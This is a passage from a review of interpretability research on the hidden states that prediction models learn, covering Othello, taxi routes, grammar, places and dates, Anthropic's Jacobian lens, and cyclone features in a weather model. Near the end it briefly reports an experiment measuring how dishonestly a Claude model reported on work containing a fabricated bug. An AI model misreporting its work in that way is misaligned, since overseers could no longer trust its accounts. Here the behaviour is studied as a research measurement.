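The linear code greatly reduces the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computes the board, since a weighted sum is too simple to calculate flips from a list of moves. It also makes the model's board easier to edit. Adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method, and erased a disc with an average of 0.02.

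The model does not seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues trained a probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, then removed the directions the probe used. A new probe trained on what remained was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels.

Separate probes for the 64 squares still miss some of the game's structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) note in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that squares and colours are distinct concepts, but unrelated probes don't capture what "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" have in common.

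### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models of different designs: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as how to play. They report accuracies of up to 99% in a test that links the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and high similarity between the board features of different models. The 99% is a best result and not a good guide to typical accuracy, but the finding is clearly not specific to the original network.

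The board code does not depend on the exact rules either. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions. In one version, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. A probe trained on one game could edit the model's board for the other nearly as well as a probe trained on that other game. The mixed models therefore used largely the same board code for both games, even though the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

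A third version kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the ordinary and scrambled games looked unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes aligned the same way. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the activations. When they applied it partway through an ordinary game, the model predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. The arrangement of the model's code therefore depends on the game rather than on which token names each square.

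### A board computed by local rules

These results don't show how the model works out the board. Nanda and colleagues found an early sign that it doesn't just use the obvious method, which is to replay the game from the four centre discs and apply the flipping rule after each move. From about move 30, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed late predictions as expected, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also uses simpler computations alongside the board late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway.

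Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced some of the model's computations and found rules about small parts of the board. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", since a disc on A4 often captures discs in line with it. The rule is sometimes wrong, because the move can't always capture the discs on those squares, and later layers then have to correct the result. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

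Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the later layers that identified 75% of these 1,036 patterns with almost no misses or false alarms. Their best guess was that the model's whole algorithm is a collection of independent rules of thumb, although they could not rule out that it also learned a compact general procedure.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. They then silenced the neurons that detected one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different one did.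 Outside the central area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. This tenfold difference indicates that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

A model can use local rules and still represent the board. The neuron for A4 adds to the same directions that the linear probe reads, so it helps build the board representation. Many neurons in layers 5 and 6 then use that representation to find legal moves. Their activity follows from the states of the squares, and decision trees trained on the probe's readings predicted it about as well as trees trained on the true board. However, Singh and colleagues cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), which identified circuits that pass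 changes of ownership from one move to later ones without following local rules.

The local rules are evidence against the idea that the model replays the game. Replaying takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers. A transformer also can't feed the finished board from one move back into the early layers that work on the next, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. One reader who commented on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that, for this reason, the rules differ less from a real algorithm than they seem to. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, an outsider could mistake them for unrelated rules. It is still unknown whether the model's rules follow from some short description.

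Rules that are only usually right should sometimes produce illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability the model gave to illegal moves started low and rose to 7.1% by move 58. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, 0.01%, partly because they counted only the top prediction. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game, so the model's internal board and its predictions get worse together, though this does not show that one causes the other.

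Cao and colleagues also fed the model games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of violation from each other. A simpler detector, which used no labels, measured how far the activations moved between consecutive turns. When comparing one illegal move with one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher 68% of the time, and 75% of the time when applied to sparse autoencoder features. The activations therefore carry some information about whether a move is legal, as well as about the resulting board.

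### Testing a street map from the outside

City streets are structured like a board game, with intersections as board positions and turns as moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The model received the origin, the destination and the turns so far, such as "N NW NE", and predicted the next turn. It was expected to represent the taxi's position on the street map, though it was never given the map.

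Researchers trained separate transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths through simulated traffic, and random walks. On the usual tests, nearly 100% of the turns each model predicted were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

A model can score well on legal next moves without representing anything about its world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They prove that a model has recovered all the rules if its set of legal next moves is exactly right after every sequence, but a model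 that is nearly right may have recovered almost none of them.

Their own tests extend further ahead and use the same principle as causal states, that two histories are equivalent if they allow the same futures. The compression test uses two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks whether the model also gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. A single continuation that doesn't meet this threshold counts as a failure. The distinction test uses routes that have reached different intersections and checks whether the model distinguishes the continuations that are possible after only one of the routes.

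| Training routes | Position probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The last two columns show what happened when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones. With one turn in ten replaced, nearly all the routes from the two models trained on shortest paths were invalid. The random-walk model handled random detours well, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take its least likely legal turn 75% of the time.

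Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their method kept the true intersections and used real streets wherever possible, adding a new street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took routes from the true map and inserted random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the model's map. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map of New York.

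Two versions of Othello-GPT got very different results on the same tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and made near-perfect predictions despite detours. The other version, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 games between expert players, scored 0.00 on compression, and random changes to one move in ten left only 5% of its games valid. Expert games cover a small, unusual part of what the rules allow, and there were far fewer of them than random games, so either difference could explain the result.

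### Looking for the map inside

A driver with a perfect map can still make wrong turns if he is mistaken about which intersection he is at. A map drawn from a model's routes can't show this kind of error, because it attributes every wrong turn to a wrong street. For this reason, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the random-walk model, a transformer with 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026).

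They gave each intersection v a direction

u_v = c_v − c̄,

where c_v is the average of the activations when the taxi is at v, and c̄ is the average over all intersections. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

To find out whether the model used them, they looked for pairs of intersections, X and T, that were each one turn away from the same destination, but by different turns. When the taxi was at X, they subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the one for T. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used the directions for random intersections.

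A map has to show how streets connect intersections as well as where the intersections are. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction then grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. Separate linear probes for each kind of turn predicted the next intersection correctly in 89.2% of cases, at intersections they had not been trained on.

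The model also represents the direction of the destination as a position on a circle, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 turns, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The model therefore uses its map to identify the turns possible at the current intersection, and the compass to favour those that lead towards the destination.

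### Why a good map can produce bad routes

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the model stores its intersections. It has 4,516 intersection directions in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in 244. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which is known as superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about two-thirds strength on the other. If the correct signal is weak, a little noise can make the wrong intersection the most active, and the model is then more likely to predict turns that are legal there.

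Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so when the model places the taxi at the wrong intersection, it will often still choose a legal turn. It can then recover, because it estimates the taxi's position partly from the positions it computed for earlier turns. Vafa and other researchers had already found that sequence models tend to group states with the same legal next moves, which they regarded as a weakness. The taxi model groups intersections in this way but also represents each one distinctly.

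Vafa and colleagues drew their maps from unusually hard journeys. Training rides started a median of 9 turns from their destination, while the test journeys started 32 turns away. The signal for the current intersection was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test. Even so, only 8.5% of the test rides included an illegal turn. In roughly a quarter of the errors, the signal for the correct intersection was still the strongest, but weaker signals for wrong intersections raised the probability of illegal turns enough to cause the error. Removing this noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 90% in those cases. Weakening the correct signal and adding noise could also produce illegal turns where the model had been correct.

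Detours cause errors in a similar way. A single forced turn disrupted the model's position no more than an ordinary turn did. But the least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours leave the taxi still far from its goal after many turns, where the signal is weak.

The failures on the compression test arose during the long continuations, not from confusion about where the two routes end. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the shared intersection correctly almost every time.

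But interference explains only some of the model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct intersection's signal after every turn, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the model's routes do not follow one consistent map, but the model had learned the streets, contrary to what they inferred.

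The reanalysis is much less favourable to the models trained on shortest paths. In the one trained without traffic, only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% accuracy threshold, and a linear probe predicted the next intersection correctly for 23.5% of turns, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk model. Yet both shortest-path models had a working goal compass. On efficient routes, the direction of the destination and the rough layout of nearby streets may be enough to predict most turns, so the compass is a plausible shortcut variable. Random walks often head the wrong way, so predicting which turns are possible depends more on knowing the exact intersection.

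A similar order appeared during training. A smaller random-walk model developed the compass and the ability to pick out legal turns before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Training a model of the same size to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised the probe's accuracy at predicting the next intersection from 81.9% to 94.8%. The extra task directly rewards knowledge of the streets, because the next internal state depends on where each turn leads.

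## Text: grammar, places and intermediate steps in language models

Sentences also have a hidden state that a predictor has to track. In "the dogs that the boy feeds bark", the verb "bark" is plural because of a noun five words earlier, although a singular noun and a singular verb come in between. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, began this line of research long before similar work on game records or taxi routes. He tested whether a network would learn to track such things just from predicting the next word. In an earlier experiment, on sentences of two or three words, his network had learned to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects. The 1991 experiment added relative clauses, which can nest inside each other.

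### Grammar in 70 hidden units

At each step, Elman's network received one word and a copy of its own 70 hidden activations from the step before. Each of the 23 vocabulary items, including the full stop, had its own input unit. The sentences came from an artificial grammar in which subjects and verbs agreed in number. "Chase" and "feed" needed an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. Nothing in the input marked a word as a noun, a plural or a subject.

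The network could not learn the task when Elman gave it the full range of sentences from the start. He therefore began with 10,000 simple sentences, then used new sets in which 25%, 50% and finally 75% of sentences had relative clauses. The best predictions required certain variables with either order of training, but the network learned them only when it trained on easier sentences first.

After the staged training, Elman compared the network's predictions on new sentences with the true probabilities of each next word. The error was 0.177, compared with 1.92 for a predictor that treats all words as equally likely. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys". "Chases" needs an object, but "boys" already fills that role, so the network did not predict a noun.

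To see how the network did this, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The activations for the two sentences differed along the second component after the first word, remained different through the identical words "who boys chase", and converged after the main verb. In this grammar, whether the subject is singular or plural doesn't affect anything after the main verb, so an ideal predictor could also discard this information there.

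Other components separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that can't take one. In the plane of the first and eleventh components, a relative clause followed the same path as a main clause but was shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it was shifted further. This code for depth degraded after about three levels. The degradation did more harm when one clause interrupted another than when clauses followed one another at the end of a sentence, because after an interruption the network had to return to an earlier subject.

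The network also kept information it didn't need for prediction, distinguishing between some histories that allow the same continuations. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", it could have used exactly the same states for the second relative clause as for the first without predicting any worse, but it used different ones.

Elman chose the components by looking at plots, and he did not test whether editing the activations changed the predictions. A recurrent network retains traces of earlier words even before training, so the separation between "boy" and "boys" is weak evidence by itself. The separation disappears at the main verb, which is better evidence because a trace would more likely fade gradually.

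### Places and dates

Three decades later, researchers ran similar tests on models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used base versions of Llama-2, which had learned only to predict the next token. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained a linear ridge probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places it had not been trained on. Similar probes reached 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of them obscure. Nonlinear probes did little better.

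A good map can come from a model that has no map. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe can then learn to calculate

latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0),

which puts every place at the centre of its country. The geography would be in the probe's weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries the probe hadn't seen. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model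 represents position, since it might have other yes-or-no features that don't follow borders. The error rose much less for dates, from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures when they left out a whole century.

They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or date. In the smallest model, they held the activity of one of these neurons at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book, so the model uses the neuron when it predicts dates.

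Other researchers found similar representations. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that linear probes could read city coordinates from two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions to study how models represent the positions of objects in a described scene.

The main dispute is over how much of this the language model has to work out. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. These vectors predicted much of the same information about places and dates. The language models did better. Where the paper could examine their advantage, it came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century,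 and much less from arranging places within a country or people within a century, which is what a map or timeline would add. Part of the remaining advantage came from knowing which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which remove that ambiguity, predicted year of death as well as Llama-2 with 7 billion weights.

Most of the map therefore fails Li and colleagues' first condition for a learned variable, because an equally simple method can read it from static vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts contain such shapes. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. If M is the table of these frequencies, then

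M_ij = f(i − j),

where the difference wraps around from December to January. The principal directions of any such table are waves around the year. One slow wave and a copy of it shifted by three months give each month two coordinates, and those coordinates place the twelve months on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues found that the circle persists even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They prove that it will persist if a latent variable controls the statistics. The time of year, for example, affects how often each month's name appears near words like "snow" or "harvest", so these frequencies still reflect the order of the months. This supports the premise that latent variables shape the data, but it also means a very simple predictor can recover the variable without a chain of intermediate steps.

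A model can still use a shape that it inherited from word statistics. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop. Moving the activations along the loop changed the model's answer one day at a time, while moving them in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. The researchers took these activations from a late layer and grouped them by the correct answer, so the experiment shows how the model represents an outcome it is about to output, not how it represents an intermediate step.

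### A concept between question and answer

Questions that take two steps are a more direct test. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced hidden reasoning steps and the planning of poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method, circuit tracing, splits the activations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and calculates how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming couplets, the model activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these features, it wrote a line with a different ending.

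In July 2026, Anthropic followed this with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used a new tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens measures which words a small change in the activations would make the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so it reflects the usual effect of an activation across contexts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The paper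 calls this part of the activity the J-space. It compares it to a global workspace, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

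The swap might have worked because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the middle concept worked best in earlier layers than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model computes the animal before the number of legs. In another test, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in successively later layers.

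The rhyme experiment had a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned ending "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending affects the words that lead up to it.

Anthropic also invited outside comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, worked on the Othello probes and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two of his students repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He considers the core claims replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. He suggests that either his team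 made a mistake or Qwen is less capable.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle concept. This matters because Nanda describes how a model could answer such questions without taking two steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could add a general direction for French things to one for capital cities. The sum would point to Paris even if the model never identified France. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy to rule this out, but he finds the difference in depth in Claude convincing evidence of a separate middle step. For now, the best evidence for such a step comes from models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

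The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel is more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He points out that the lens selects activity by its effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that this activity affects what the model reports. The paper divides the layers into an early band, a workspace and a final band that prepares the output, but describes the line between the last two as "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel also cites an early outside analysis that did not find three sharply separated bands in open models. These problems are serious for the comparison with consciousness, but less serious for the spider experiment, in which the swapped word never appears in the output. Hoel also accepts that the property may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

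### Prediction or later training

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, write that the J-space appears "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". This is a version of the argument that concepts form because they help with prediction, but learning to predict text is only the first part of how Anthropic trains Claude. After this stage, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some scores come from human ratings, and others from checking whether an answer is correct. A model that computes "spider" on the way to "8" would score better on such questions, so this later training might have produced the concept.

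Anthropic's researchers compared a finished model with its base version to see what the later training had changed. They report that the J-space exists in the base model and affects its output, so later training can't be its only source. They don't know when it appears during pretraining. The success rates for the spider swap and similar swaps come from finished models, so they don't show how well these swaps would work in a pure predictor.

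The comparison also revealed concepts that the later training added or strengthened. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the finished model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", whereas at the same word in the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained such concepts into a model. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical considerations. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks where it had to report on work that included a fabricated software bug. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space, and the average dishonesty score had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for these words raised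 the score to 0.22. So even a concept shown to affect a finished model's behaviour may have come from a later stage of training. This concern doesn't apply to the results from Elman's network, Othello-GPT and the base Llama-2 models.

### Concepts that text already names

Learning intermediate steps from text is easier than it looks, even for a model trained only on prediction, because text already contains the concepts that people found useful for explaining the world. People write that spiders spin webs and that a spider has eight legs. To predict those sentences, a model has to learn each half of the two-step question separately, and both sentences name the middle concept, the spider. Worked solutions in textbooks also give the steps in order. By contrast, the scene classifier never received the label "bed", and the Othello record doesn't include the state of the disc on D5. The language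 model still has to learn to combine the two facts about spiders without writing down the middle concept.

The Jacobian lens makes this limitation worse, because it can only find concepts named by a single token. It is good at showing that models reuse human concepts, but it can't show whether they form concepts nobody has named. Grammar better supports the claim about prediction, because Elman's network learned the distinctions "singular" and "subject" even though its sentences contained no word for either.

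A model doesn't necessarily use the named version of a concept to predict text. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Claude must therefore also represent the language in another form, which it relies on for ordinary prediction.

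Line length is a clearer example, because the text never states it. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will break, which depends on how many characters the line already has. Tokens vary in length, so the model can't get this number by counting them. Claude broke lines at about the right place, but the lens showed almost no number words as it did so. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, number words appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

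## Weather: cyclones inside a forecasting model

Weather models learn from numbers on a grid. Nothing in the data is labeled, so a storm is just a pattern in those numbers. Much of the research on what these models represent has used GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind.

GraphCast's input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, and the outcome it predicts is the state six hours from now. *GraphCast* (2022) describes each state as 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for every point on a global grid with quarter-degree spacing. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as input for the next step, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

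A mesh of 40,962 nodes spread over the globe sits between the two grids. It starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and each of six refinements splits every triangle into four. The mesh keeps the connections from every round, so only nodes from the early rounds have long-range links. An encoder turns the grid values around each node into 512 numbers, the nodes exchange information along the links in 16 successive layers, and a decoder turns the result back into grid values.

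The model learned from 1979 to 2017 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Its loss is the squared error of its predictions, and the data has no storm labels. To measure how well it predicts cyclones, its developers had to run a separate tracking program on the forecasts.

The expected variables are the mid-sized features that meteorologists use to explain the weather: tropical cyclones, convection (the rise of warm, moist air) and vorticity (the local rotation of the wind). They differ from the colour of the disc on D5 in Othello, which never appears in the game record. A cyclone's low pressure and circling winds appear in both the input and the output, so a cyclone only partly meets Li and colleagues' conditions for a learned, emergent variable. The model could add a single variable that summarises the whole pattern.

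The gap is also small. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, measured how much of the forecast is present at each layer. They fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to those of the last layer, then ran GraphCast's own decoder on the result. Even when they skipped all 16 layers, so that no node had exchanged information with another, the error for most variables was only 30–70% of the error of a forecast of no change. Nearly every further layer improved the forecast a little, first in its large patterns and later in finer detail. The fitted map may do some of the predicting, but the current values around a place are clearly very useful for predicting its next ones, so training can improve the forecast gradually.

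### A feature that follows cyclones

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) attached a sparse autoencoder to layer 8, halfway through the mesh layers. The autoencoder rewrote the 512 numbers at each node as 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at once. Some of these features matched daytime heating over deserts, the rain belt near the equator, and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour.

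Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so it would have to infer the ice to represent it. A feature could also follow the ice's usual advance and retreat by combining the time of year with each node's position, both of which are inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette say that they have shown only a correlation.

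For cyclones, the researchers used an existing dataset of weather maps on which people had outlined storms, and fitted a separate probe to each feature. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone with the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged. The best feature scored 0.48, equivalent to 48% on both measures. This is far better than guessing, because only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone. The best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01. The autoencoder made much less difference for atmospheric rivers, where one of the original numbers already scored 0.30, perhaps because these rivers closely follow the humidity in the input.

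As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. Its features also followed daily and yearly cycles, because the weather does, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

They then edited the cyclone feature in a forecast that began on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was starting to intensify rapidly. At every step they multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the layer's activity unchanged. Larger factors produced stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors produced a weaker storm. The largest factor made the storm grow out of control, but with the others the storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land.

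MacMillan and Ouellette worried that the feature might detect only rotating wind. If so, amplifying it might speed up the wind without lowering the pressure to match. In a real cyclone the two are linked by an approximate balance of forces,

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Moderately edited storms kept to this balance. The model therefore treats the feature as something like the strength of a storm. But the later layers may have restored the balance after the edit, a possibility the researchers raise, so the physics need not be in the feature itself.

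### One storm, several features

A cyclone has a position, an intensity and a pattern of pressure, and a single feature may represent only some of these. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's features with these attributes for 205 cyclones, every six hours through 2018 and 2019.

In the main autoencoder for layer 8, one feature matched the cyclones' positions with a median F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for the next best feature. Its activity also followed the pattern of low pressure around each storm, with a median correlation of 0.64. The match changed over a storm's life. While Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, the feature was weak and patchy. F1 reached 0.85 on 1 September, when the storm was well developed, and the feature later faded while the storm was still present. The feature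 may therefore represent well-organised cyclones, a narrower concept than the one meteorologists use.

To measure how widely each attribute was spread, Liu and colleagues gave every feature i a share pᵢ of the total match and calculated

N = 1 / Σpᵢ².

N equals 1 if a single feature accounts for the whole match, and n if n features contribute equally. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure probably overstates the spread, because a feature only has to come closer to a storm's strength than an inactive feature would. A feature that is moderately active in every storm therefore scores well without distinguishing strong storms from weak ones. The overlap between position and pressure pattern was more concentrated, with an N of 4.4.

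Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on layer 8 from different random starts. The best feature's F1 for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one case a different feature matched the pressure pattern better. But in all five, the information about cyclones was spread across several features, some of which matched more than one attribute. This information is therefore a stable property of GraphCast, but how it is divided into features depends partly on the autoencoder.

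Liu and colleagues also repeated the analysis on all 16 layers, comparing each layer's best position feature with the storm's current location and its location six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the current location at least as well as the later one, but from layer 8 onwards it matched the later location better. The cyclone feature in the deeper layers may therefore already be part of the forecast rather than a step towards it. They did not test whether the model uses these features.

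### Amplifying convection and vorticity

GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly cyclones intensify. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested whether editing features from MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder could correct this. They chose one feature that is active where air rises unusually strongly, which they labelled convection, and one that is active where low-level vorticity is unusually high. The labels are based on statistical associations, and Gu and Last warn that these don't prove the features represent those processes.

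They ran four-day forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms. At every step, within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position, they replaced a feature's activity f with

f′ = f + (α − 1) max(f − f_normal, 0),

where f_normal is its usual activity at that place and time of year when there is no storm. Setting α to 0 removes the excess that comes with the storm, 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and 2 doubles the excess.

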